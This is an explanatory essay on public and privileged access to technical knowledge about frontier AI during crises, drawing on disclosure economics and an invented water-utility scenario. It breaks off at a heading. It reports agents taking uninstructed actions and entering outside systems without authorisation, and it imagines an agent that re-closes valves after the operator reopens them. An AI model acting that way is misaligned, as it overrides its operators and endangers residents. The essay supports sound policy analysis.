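# Public access to technical knowledge about advanced AI and society's capacity to respond to crises

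## Who needs to know what about an AI system in a crisis

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can draft text, write software and analyse documents without separate training for each task. Many companies now run such models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, use tools such as control software or web browsers, and work with little human supervision. Most frontier AI firms practise closed development, which means they sell access to a model through an app or online interface but keep its inner workings, training details and much of their testing private.

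Closed development produces an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that another lacks and needs for a decision. The second *International AI Safety Report*, written at the request of governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists the main facts that developers know: what data went into a model, what safety problems came up while they built it and how it performed in internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company. The leading companies also run systems in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders can't close the gap by building a copy, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies have respectable reasons for secrecy, such as security and protecting trade secrets, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data.

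The asymmetry in knowledge about AI systems mostly troubles researchers and regulators, but in a crisis it also affects people who may never have dealt with an AI developer, such as the night operator of a water treatment plant. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Laws add the category of serious incident, which someone has a duty to report because of its severity, and the threshold differs from law to law. A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed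 actions that compromise the limits its operator set. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent examples in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems without authorisation.

### The kinds of knowledge at issue

Knowing what a model can do, and how well, is most useful before anything goes wrong. Developers publish some of this information in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that companies also disclose expected capability levels and training dates before they start training a model. Testers could then reserve staff, and governments could prepare their cyber defences, police and schools. Transformer's opinion piece *We need to know what’s happening with AI* similarly argues that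 biosecurity experts need to hear about a dangerous capability related to biological weapons as soon as the company finds it.

Known failures are the conditions under which a model goes wrong. Developers see far more of these than anyone else, but still miss some. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company could only conjecture afterwards that several changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial alone. A utility that calls the developer during a crisis may well find that the developer's engineers cannot explain the fault either.

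Safeguards are the filters, monitors, approval steps and shut-off controls around a model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two things often called safeguards. There is little danger in a company describing how it shapes a model's behaviour in training, but the details of a particular monitor or classifier could show an attacker how to evade it.

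Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Hardly anyone handling an emergency needs the weights themselves, but responders do need to know whether someone has stolen them, because the developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's machines. An investigator may want white-box access, which allows inspection of the model's weights and internal workings, rather than black-box access, which only allows queries.

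Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Charnock and colleagues instead define it by task, so they include a publicly sold model if it also does sensitive work in-house, such as generating training data. An accident with an internally deployed model can begin where customers can't see it. If developers will disclose only a little, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how the internal models differ from the public ones, what safeguards surround them, which worrying behaviours staff watch for and how they plan to react, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

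Investigating a particular incident requires logs as well as general knowledge of the model, because an agent's failure seldom lies in a single answer. Pustozerova and colleagues, who gathered the views of 23 experts on attacks against agents, recommend that investigators reconstruct the whole path to the incident, including messages, tool use, reads and writes to the agent's memory, its degree of autonomy, and its handovers to other agents. No single party necessarily holds the full record. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), logs from the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, may be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while logs from the tool's provider may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. Public incident databases rarely contain either. Ezell and colleagues observe that these databases rely on voluntary reports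 and usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

### Audiences and stages

Citizens, affected organisations, regulators, emergency responders and independent researchers all have some claim to technical knowledge about an AI system, and their needs differ across preparation, detection, response and learning afterwards. Detection should be a separate stage because the developer of a closed system may notice trouble before the victim does. The notification lag is the time between when a developer detects an incident and when it notifies those affected. During that time, the victim may not know there is anything to contain.

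*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early scheme for who should receive what information. Only government bodies would receive details of training and deployment. Government bodies, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, incident and near-miss reports, and descriptions of safeguards. The scheme has no separate category for water companies, fire brigades or residents, presumably because it was meant to improve oversight and developers' practices. The table adds these groups, but its entries for them are inferred from the decisions each group has to make and have not been tested.

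| Audience | Preparation | Detection | Response | Learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Which essential services rely on AI agents; what to do if one fails | Where official warnings appear; how to report a fault | What is unsafe, what to do now, when to expect more news | A plain account of cause, harm and remedy |
| Affected organisations | Known failures, safeguards and permissions of the product; how to disconnect it | Direct warning that their system is involved | Affected accounts and model versions; containment steps; first logs | Full logs; probable cause; conditions for safe reuse |
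| Regulators | Capabilities, safeguards, internal deployment; which sectors depend on the model | Early notice, including notice of near misses | Spread among customers; any theft of weights | Logs, earlier test results, and enough access to check the developer's account |
| Emergency responders | Likely effects on services they rely on; fallback plans; a contact at the developer | Notice that a service is failing | Physical effects, likely duration, risk of recurrence or spread | Lessons for plans and exercises |
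| Independent researchers | System cards, test methods, access for testing | A channel for reporting faults they find | Little, unless responders ask for specialist help | Redacted logs; white-box access where the cause may lie inside the model |

### Access, and the ability to use it

Much of the information in the table does not need to be public. Public access covers information that anyone can obtain without special permission. Privileged access is information or system access that a developer gives to selected outsiders, such as regulators or contracted evaluators, usually in confidence. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised some of each, and said they would share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, where publication would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information. In Belfield's example of security, a company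 could state publicly that its data centre meets its commitments, and tell the government which security level it has reached and how.

Privileged access puts everyone outside the arrangement at a disadvantage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 study of outside reviews within AI companies, covers terms ranging from total secrecy, under which the public never learns that a review took place, to detailed or continuing public reports. Under one possible contract, the developer could block the findings, but the review's purpose and dates would still be made public. A fire chief reading that notice would learn that a review had taken place but not what it found. Outsiders without access to internal models can also hardly confirm what a developer reports about them, as Charnock and colleagues concede.

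Recipients also need to be able to use the information they get. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to be independent and to have enough security to protect the material, enough technical competence to draw conclusions from it, and the staff and legal authority to act. An agency with no engineers, for example, might be unable to act on even an excellent report.

The public may also be unaware of documents that are free to read, or find them less useful than specialists do. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it into products and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of the end-users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. End-users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. End-users also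 wanted different information when the stakes were higher. For a low-stakes query, 12% put a statement of the system's proper limits among the three features they would find most useful, compared with 44% for a health query. The respondents came largely from an online panel and the researchers' own networks, and the survey did not put them in an emergency, so the percentages will not carry over to a town without water. Still, they suggest that residents would be unlikely to turn to a system card.

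### An invented example: the agent at the water company

The case below is invented, but its background is real. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) covers a series of cyberattacks suspected to be the work of Iran-linked groups. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, more than 30 community systems in Minnesota were attacked over two days in late July, and most kept running by switching to manual control. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* reports at least 12 affected states and boil-water notices in some places. The attacks targeted control equipment, and none of these accounts involves a utility's own AI agent.

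Suppose a regional utility serving 400,000 people runs an AI agent that schedules its pumps and valves. A software supplier built the agent on a closed frontier model. At two in the morning, the agent starts closing valves in the northern district. When the night operator reopens them, the agent closes them again.

In the first hour, the operator needs to know how to disconnect the agent from the controls, whether the agent can reach the valves another way, and how to run the pumps by hand. This information should already be in the control room. The fire service needs to know which hydrants have lost pressure and for how long, so that it can send tankers, but it doesn't need the name of the model. The regulator needs notice of the event and the names of the supplier and the developer. Residents need to know whether the water is safe to drink and whether to store some.

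Only the developer can say whether it changed the underlying model that night, what its own monitors recorded, and whether agents at its other customers are behaving the same way. The last of these matters most to people outside the district. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

By the end of the first day, the operator wants a list of every setting the agent changed and enough information to decide whether to reconnect it. The utility's own control records can supply the list, but the utility has to ask others for the rest. The supplier holds the agent's instructions and tool permissions, and the developer holds the model's test history and any reasoning records it keeps from customers. The fire service needs to know whether water pressure could fail again that night and whether the neighbouring brigades it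 would call on have the same problem. The regulator must decide whether to tell other utilities to switch to manual control, which depends largely on what the developer knows about its other customers. Residents need water test results, directions to bottled water, and a frank statement of what the utility does not yet know.

A security firm and an AI company held different evidence about an attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attackers used commercial AI models but failed to breach the control systems. Analysts at Dragos, the security firm, worked from 350 files and other traces of the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson was able to say which of the company's models were used and for what kind of work, and that the company had banned the accounts.

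Over the following months, people want to know why it happened. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors, such as training or standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a faulty tool or malicious text in something the agent read; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misread or misjudged its situation. The invented utility can examine its own sensors and tools but not the agent's training, and it cannot find out by itself whether the developer had seen similar behaviour in tests, in internal deployment or in another customer's near miss. The regulator needs that history to tell an unforeseeable fault from a known risk that nobody passed on. Delay can also destroy evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. The fire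 service needs enough of the findings to revise its plans, and residents need enough to judge whether they want the agent back.

On these assumptions, the knowledge that only the developer has is of little use for restoring the water in the first hour, but very useful for preventing a similar failure there or in another town. A utility whose staff had forgotten how to work the valves by hand would need the developer's help much sooner.

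### What to ask of the evidence

Whether wider access would improve the outcome is an empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on the effectiveness of measures to build resilience against AI risks.

Access to information does not always change what people do. Behaviour stays the same when nobody reads a warning, or when a report goes to an agency that cannot analyse it.

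Information may not reduce harm even when people act on it, and disclosure can also lead to worse conduct. Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility that a duty to disclose safety tests would lead some developers to test less rigorously.

Sharing technical details about an AI system can create an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. The details that let a utility check a safeguard may also let an intruder avoid it. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about leaks from incident reports and attacks on the reporting systems themselves. Whether defenders or attackers gain more may depend on how quickly each can act on what they learn.

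## What theory predicts about disclosure and secrecy

Economists have studied information asymmetry since at least 1970, mostly in markets where the seller knows how good a product is and the buyer does not. Their models leave out nearly everything that happens during an emergency, but they give exact conditions under which a company that knows its product is unsafe would admit it without a law requiring it to. The case for secrecy comes from separate work on security and dangerous research, and it depends on how fast defenders and attackers can use the same fact.

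### Lemons and unravelling

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that owners value a car at its quality while buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys. At a lower price, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is again worth less to buyers than the price. In this example no car sells at any price, because owners know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, they would sell at a price that reflected the average car.

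The lemons argument has little force for a frontier model's writing or code, because a buyer can try those out in an afternoon. It applies better to how an agent behaves in rare conditions, which a customer may not see for years. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. A developer that spends a year making its agent harder to mislead would improve the reputation of agents in general, including its competitors'. Such a market would probably supply too much visible performance and too little hidden safety. Akerlof also lists institutions that limit the problem without requiring the buyer to understand the product, such as guarantees, licences and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere.

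Two papers from 1981 reached almost the opposite conclusion by assuming that sellers can prove their claims. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer expects an empty box. The seller foresees this and prints the true number.

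The argument is called unravelling, and five hypothetical AI developers illustrate it. Their agents score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test that everybody trusts, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If all five stay silent, customers expect the average, 50, so the developers at 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The three silent firms now average 30, so the developer at 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer at 30 also publishes. The last developer gains nothing from silence because customers have worked out its score.

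In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport one. He will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would, so the buyer's opinion is always at least as high as the full truth warrants. But a buyer who reasons correctly cannot be too optimistic on average, so the buyer's opinion must match the truth every time.

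Under these assumptions, a law against lying is enough, and a law that requires disclosure adds nothing. Grossman chose the assumptions to isolate that question, and frontier AI meets few of them. His examples of checkable claims are the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box, and his example of an uncheckable one is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its agent is safe is like the doctor's claim. A statement that the agent refused 98 of 100 listed requests is closer to the diamond example, provided that outsiders can run the same 100 requests on the same model, which they can't do when the model is deployed only internally.

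Milgrom's buyer must also have the unusual ability to both check the seller's facts and tell whether the seller has left anything out. A utility reading a system card can't tell whether anything is missing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of findings, and shows that the seller may then always report the most favourable ones. A fire chief with one free hour would therefore receive the most favourable findings that fit into that hour. To interpret them correctly, he would have to assume that every omitted finding was no better than the worst one included, which is a lot to expect of someone without training in game theory.

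Where quality is too hard to describe or check, Grossman suggests that a warranty can reveal it instead. Few buyers can judge how well a car was built, but anyone can see that it has broken down, so a maker who won't pay for breakdowns reveals that he thinks his cars are unreliable. A developer could likewise promise to pay for any damage its agent causes. But Grossman's result requires the chance of a breakdown to depend only on the seller's quality, and a utility's own settings affect what its agent does. The warranty also covers only the buyer. A town that loses its water is not a party to the contract, and its losses could exceed what the developer can pay.

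The whole unravelling argument has the same gap, because it depends on the price that customers offer. If the people at risk are not the customers, and the customers don't care enough about them, the developer loses no money by staying silent about that risk.

### When silence may mean ignorance

Unravelling also stops early when publication is costly, whether through auditors' fees, lawsuits or secrets revealed to competitors. Suppose firms' safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each firm knows its own level but must pay a cost c to publish it. If firms below x stay silent, their average safety is x/2, and the firm at x is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when x − c = x/2. This gives x = 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the least safe fifth of firms silent.

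Firms may withhold information even when disclosing it is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would change the firm's price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how a product seller with bad enough results can stay silent and pass for one with no results. An AI company with bad test results could similarly let outsiders believe it never ran the test.

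A simple version of Dye's model shows how much this shelter is worth. Safety again runs evenly from 0 to 1, each firm has measured its own safety with probability p, and customers pay the level of safety that they expect. Suppose that firms which know they are below some level x stay silent. The silent group then includes a share 1−p of all firms that never measured, with an average safety of 1/2, and a share p·x that measured and fell below x, with an average of x/2. The average safety of the whole silent group is

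[(1−p)/2 + p·x²/2] ÷ [(1−p) + p·x].

A firm at exactly x must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it x, and silence, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives (1−p)/2 + p·x²/2 = (1−p)·x + p·x², or

p·x²/2 + (1−p)·x − (1−p)/2 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is x = √(1−p) ÷ (1 + √(1−p)). The table works it out for four values of p.

| Chance that a firm has measured (p) | Level below which informed firms stay silent (x) | Silent firms, as a share of all firms | Silent firms that know their result, as a share of silent firms |
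|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of firms have measured the safety of their products, most silent firms have nothing to report, which makes it easier for the others to withhold bad results. Silence becomes more suspicious as more firms measure. But even when 99 firms in 100 have measured, the worst 9% of those can still stay silent and be mistaken for firms that haven't. Emergency planners would most want to know about the products of these worst firms.

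So far p has been fixed, but firms have some choice over whether to test. Suppose customers can't see whether a firm has tested. A firm that doesn't test earns x. A firm that tests publishes any result above x and withholds the rest, and earns (1 + x²)/2 on average. Testing is therefore worth (1−x)²/2, which is 0.17 when p is 0.5 and 0.24 when p is 0.8. The freedom to withhold bad results makes testing attractive, and it becomes more attractive as other firms test, because customers then think less of a firm that publishes nothing.

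Now suppose that the law requires every firm to publish any test results it has, and that firms obey. Customers then know that a firm that publishes nothing hasn't tested, so they expect its score to be 0.5. A firm that tests is judged by its true score, which also averages 0.5. Testing therefore gains the firm nothing on average, so even a small cost is a reason to skip it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, prove in general that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is compulsory, a result they rightly call paradoxical.

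The calculation shows why developers might test less rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues worry, but it probably overstates the effect for AI. It assumes that developers test only to get a better price. They also test to find and fix faults, and they need to know what a model can do before they can sell it. The incentive not to test should be strongest for tests that have no use in product development and might produce embarrassing results, such as a test of whether an agent can get around its own shut-off control.

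More testing is not always better. In the example above, the tests make no product safer and only change which firms customers pay, so the money spent on them is a loss. But this kind of model leaves out tests that help people prepare, such as one whose results prompt a utility to keep its manual controls in working order.

Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that decides how much to invest in learning about its product and risks a fine if it conceals what it learns. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from investigating its product. A regulator could partly avoid this trade-off by requiring developers to run tests as well as disclose the results, or at least to list which tests they ran and which they did not. Customers would then know whether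 a missing result meant that the firm had not run the test or was withholding the result.

A firm that chooses what to measure can choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate a market in which sellers make that choice, and that a planner could improve outcomes and save on testing costs by raising the standard for a pass. A utility learns from a pass that an agent met the standard, but not by how much. It also doesn't learn what the agent does when it fails, which an operator needs to know to plan for a failure.

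### Whether people distrust silence enough

All of these models assume that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or its absence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the start of unravelling, but the unravelling remained incomplete. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous, and their expectations were accurate on average.

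If customers in the five-developer example are too trusting and keep expecting 50 from any silent firm, the developers at 90 and 70 publish. The one at 50 has no reason to, and customers overrate the one at 10 by 40 points. If customers instead expect 35 from a silent firm, the developer at 50 also publishes, but the two worst stay hidden. Moderate suspicion is therefore enough to make developers publish good and middling news, but they publish the bad news, which is most relevant to a crisis, last, if at all.

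A utility's lawyers may well be warier of a supplier's silence than people in a laboratory game are. The finding about feedback is more worrying for AI. A diner who trusts a restaurant that says nothing about its hygiene may fall ill by the next morning and learn from the mistake, but a manager who trusts an AI developer that stays silent about risks could go for years without a serious failure and take this as evidence that the developer had nothing to hide. Regulators and journalists could supply some of the missing feedback by publicising what a company knew and when, but they would need the company's records to do so.

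### From information to action

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of disclosure policies in fields from finance to food, uses the term "action cycle" for the steps needed for disclosure to reduce a risk. The discloser publishes information about the risk. Users notice it, understand it and change what they do. The discloser notices the change, understands the reason for it and reduces the risk. According to the book, disclosure works when users consider the information in their ordinary decisions and the discloser considers the users' response in its own.

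Their best-known success is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County must display. Diners see the letter on the door when they are choosing where to eat, can go to another restaurant, and don't need to know anything about bacteria. Owners notice when they lose customers and know what to do about it. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 are among their failures, because most people had nothing in particular to do when the level rose from yellow to orange.

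The hypothetical water utility from the first section would have trouble at nearly every step of this cycle. Its purchasing staff might never read the developer's system card, because they bought the agent from a software supplier. If they read it and were alarmed, they might find that every other supplier used the same model. If they cancelled the contract, the developer would see a small fall in the supplier's usage and might never learn why. Residents cannot change water companies, so they would have to respond through a council or a regulator, which adds steps to the cycle, each of which could fail.

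The cycle also takes time because it depends on users repeatedly making the same choice, so it suits preparation for a crisis and learning afterwards. In the first hour of an emergency, users will not put pressure on a developer by switching products, and information helps only if someone can act on it immediately. Instructions for disconnecting the agent would help even without the cycle. Responders also want to know what the agent will do next, such as which valve it will close, and they cannot learn that from a product's safety score. Much of what theory predicts about disclosure therefore concerns whether a crisis happens, while how well people cope with one depends on different facts.

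Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure laws, mainly for chemicals and software, and their results give some idea of how often the cycle is completed.

### The case for secrecy

Information hazards can be far more serious than a wasted test, which is the worst result of disclosure in the models so far. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues them, and several of its categories fit AI. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general notion that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts is the dangerous one. These hazards call for different degrees of secrecy. A company that removes a recipe deals with the data hazard, but publicly announcing the removal may still create an idea or attention hazard. Bostrom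 warns that clumsy suppression can reveal that a secret is valuable.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes another danger, which exists even if no reader is malicious. If developers share their code and science, and possibly even information about what their systems can do, competitors catch up and the race becomes closer. A developer with a small lead may then be unable to take any safety measure that causes delay without losing that lead. However, Bostrom expects the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and he is more favorable to openness about safety measures and a developer's goals. This distinction is useful here because utilities, regulators and fire services mostly want to know about safeguards and failures, and can do without the science. Advance notice of capabilities is a harder case. Belfield's proposal, described earlier,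 that companies disclose expected capability levels before training would help governments prepare, but it would also tell competitors how quickly they needed to advance. Notifying governments confidentially would avoid most of that problem.

Bostrom catalogues the harms but does not weigh them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to do so when the concern is deliberate misuse. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. On the defenders' side, they ask how much effort will go into a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

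An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. In it, a thousand utilities run an agent with an exploitable flaw. Attackers who found the flaw on their own hit 10 utilities a week, and the developer will fix it quietly in 20 weeks. Publication would alert other attackers and raise the rate to 30 a week, but it would also make the developer and the utilities act faster, so that the fix was in place after 4 weeks. Defenders would avert 10 attacks a week for 16 weeks, or 160, while the additional attackers would add 20 a week for 4 weeks, or 80. Publication would therefore result in 80 fewer attacks overall.

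In general, if attacks occur at a weekly rate of r₀ without publication and r₁ with it, and utilities stay exposed for T₀ and T₁ weeks respectively, then publication averts r₀·(T₀ − T₁) attacks and adds (r₁ − r₀)·T₁. With the numbers above, publication averts more attacks than it adds if utilities apply the fix within about six and a half weeks. Small utilities with one part-time technician might take 10 weeks, and publication would then avert 100 attacks and add 200.

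| What the developer does | Attacks per week | Weeks of exposure | Utilities hit in 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret and fixes it quietly | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Publishes; utilities apply the fix within 4 weeks | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Publishes; utilities take 10 weeks | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Publishes a hazard that has no remedy | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Tells utilities privately, then publishes after 3 weeks | 10, then 30 | 4 | 60 |

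If a hazard has no remedy, however, publication can't shorten the exposure, so it prevents no attacks and adds 400 in the same 20 weeks, with more to follow. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed their attitude to openness from computer security, where a fix is often software that can reach millions of machines quickly. The weakness that an AI system exploits may instead lie in people or institutions. For example, a bank can't send its customers an update that stops them from believing a convincing imitation of a daughter's voice.

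Even without a technical remedy, people may be able to avoid the danger. If two-thirds of the utilities in the example disconnected the agent as soon as they learned of it, and attacks fell in proportion, the rate would drop back to 10 a week and publication would do no net harm. The case for secrecy is strongest when people can neither remedy the danger nor avoid it. Details that would help someone spread a disease that has no vaccine come close to meeting both conditions.

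The weak point in the calculation is r₁. Nobody can count the attackers whom secrecy kept from learning about a flaw, so a developer that prefers silence can always assume there are many. The calculation also assumes that secrets stay secret. If an intruder steals the developer's test results, secrecy keeps the knowledge only from defenders. Secrecy may also lengthen T₀, because outside researchers can't help repair a flaw they don't know about.

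Many failures involve no attacker. The agent in the water example closed its valves by itself. If no one can trigger a fault on purpose, r₁ equals r₀, and telling every other utility about it doesn't increase the danger. The developer may still have reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of lawsuits, but information hazards aren't one of them. Faults that an attacker could trigger are an intermediate case, and a developer may need some days to find out which kind it has. Operators of other water systems would want a warning during those days, at least so they could put someone beside the manual controls.

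### Disclosure in stages

Much of the conflict goes away if disclosure can be partial or delayed. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish after an agreed delay. In the last row of the table, the developer first tells the utilities in confidence. They spend three weeks applying the fix while the attack rate stays at 10, and the developer publishes when one week's work remains. The total is 60 utilities, half the figure for immediate publication.

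Information about a hazard can also be disclosed in parts. A notice that an AI agent may close valves without warning, with instructions for disconnecting it, gives operators most of what they need and gives attackers little. The technical account of the cause can be withheld until the fix is in place, or shared only with people who have a reason to have it. Proposals for graded access to AI systems apply the same principle to the models themselves. For a hazard with no remedy, a government could learn that the danger exists and stock up on medicines or plan evacuations without learning how to produce it.

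Disclosing in stages also has drawbacks. A confidential notice to a thousand utilities will probably leak, and if it leaks on the first day, the total goes back to 120. The fix can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old software with the new. Anyone the developer leaves off its list stays exposed without knowing it, and small utilities that bought through a supplier would tend to be left off first. The fixed delay matters because a private stage with no end date is secrecy. Confidential disclosure also removes most users from the action cycle. If only a regulator knows about a string of near misses, customers can't respond by leaving, and the regulator has to handle the whole response.

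Staging also does little about the problem in Dye's model. A developer that hasn't measured has nothing to release at any stage.

### What people exposed to a risk may claim

All of these arguments judge disclosure by its results, but a democratic argument holds that those who impose a risk on others owe them knowledge of it, even if the knowledge would not prevent a single failure. Whoever runs an AI agent on a town's water supply, for example, imposes a risk on residents who did not choose it and cannot easily leave. Residents who know of the risk can object to it, store water, vote for a council that buys something else, or go to court. If they are not told, they can do none of this, and someone else has in effect made the decision for them.

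The argument has a personal form and a political one. The personal form resembles informed consent in medicine, where a surgeon must explain the risks of an operation even to a patient who is sure to agree. It doesn't suit a water supply well, because a town of 400,000 can't run a separate system for each person who refuses. In the political form, people need only be able to hold to account those who decide on their behalf, which they can do through representatives, courts and the press. That makes it the more modest claim, and it also seems more defensible.

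Some objections concern how far such a claim extends. Every lorry imposes a small risk on strangers, but nobody thinks the driver owes each of them a briefing. So the duty to inform must begin at some level of severity and likelihood, and reasonable people will disagree about where. There must also be limits on what residents can ask to know. They can fairly ask whether an agent controls their water, how it has failed before, who answers for it and what to do if it fails again. It is much less clear that they can ask how the filter that stops intruders from taking over the agent works. But these two kinds of information can't always be separated. If the evidence that a failure is unlikely consists of confidential test results, residents who receive only the conclusion must still trust the company.

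If publishing a flaw would triple the number of attacks, a resident's right to know about it competes with everyone's claim not to be attacked, and it is hard to see why the right to know should always take priority. The democratic argument is strongest where the effects of disclosure are uncertain or roughly balanced, and there it could settle the matter in favour of openness. It looks weak when the information is a real data hazard with no remedy.

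A right to information can protect people who never exercise it. This is a reply to another objection, that hardly anyone uses such information, as the survey by Smith and colleagues suggests for system cards. One engineer, reporter or residents' group that reads the documents may be enough to start an inquiry, and officials who know that someone might look have a reason to behave. The reply holds only if somebody outside the company can use the documents, so it supports full technical publication in some cases where a plain leaflet would serve the ordinary resident better.

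Citizens could perhaps leave technical information about advanced AI to regulators with privileged access, much as they leave military secrets to ministers and committees. Such delegation is normal in democracies, but it requires that citizens know what they have delegated. Democratic theorists have often held that a secret can be legitimate if the rules for keeping it are public and open to challenge. A government could publish the categories of AI information it keeps confidential, its reasons, and the date it will review each category, without revealing any of the information itself.

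International practice only partly supports the argument. Principle 10 of the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that individuals should have appropriate access to environmental information held by public authorities, including information on hazardous materials and activities in their communities. But public authorities often don't hold the relevant information about frontier AI, which leaves the company to decide which facts are too dangerous to release. The company also stands to lose money if some of those facts come out, and residents can't tell whether it is withholding a fact for their safety or to protect its own interests.

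## Statistical studies of compulsory disclosure in chemicals and software

In 1986, the United States passed a law requiring chemical companies to disclose their toxic emissions to the public. Rules and customs for disclosing software flaws and thefts of personal data followed, and researchers have spent decades measuring the results. Their studies measure whether disclosure changes what companies do, but they provide much less evidence about how people cope in an emergency. The investigation of a fire in Texas is more useful on that question.

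### Bhopal and the right to know

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. Lori Snyder puts the toll at 2,000 dead and 100,000 injured in a paper in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop. Other estimates of the death toll are much higher. Shortly after the disaster, a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Partly in response, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986.

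The Act requires two kinds of reporting. Manufacturing plants report to the Toxics Release Inventory each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and ground or ship elsewhere, and the EPA publishes the figures for each plant. Sites that store hazardous chemicals must report their stocks to a state commission, a local emergency planning committee and the fire department, and the local committee must write a plan for accidents. Most of the statistical research concerns the inventory, which provides yearly figures for every plant, but the reports on stored chemicals would be more useful to a fire crew.

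### Share prices and emissions

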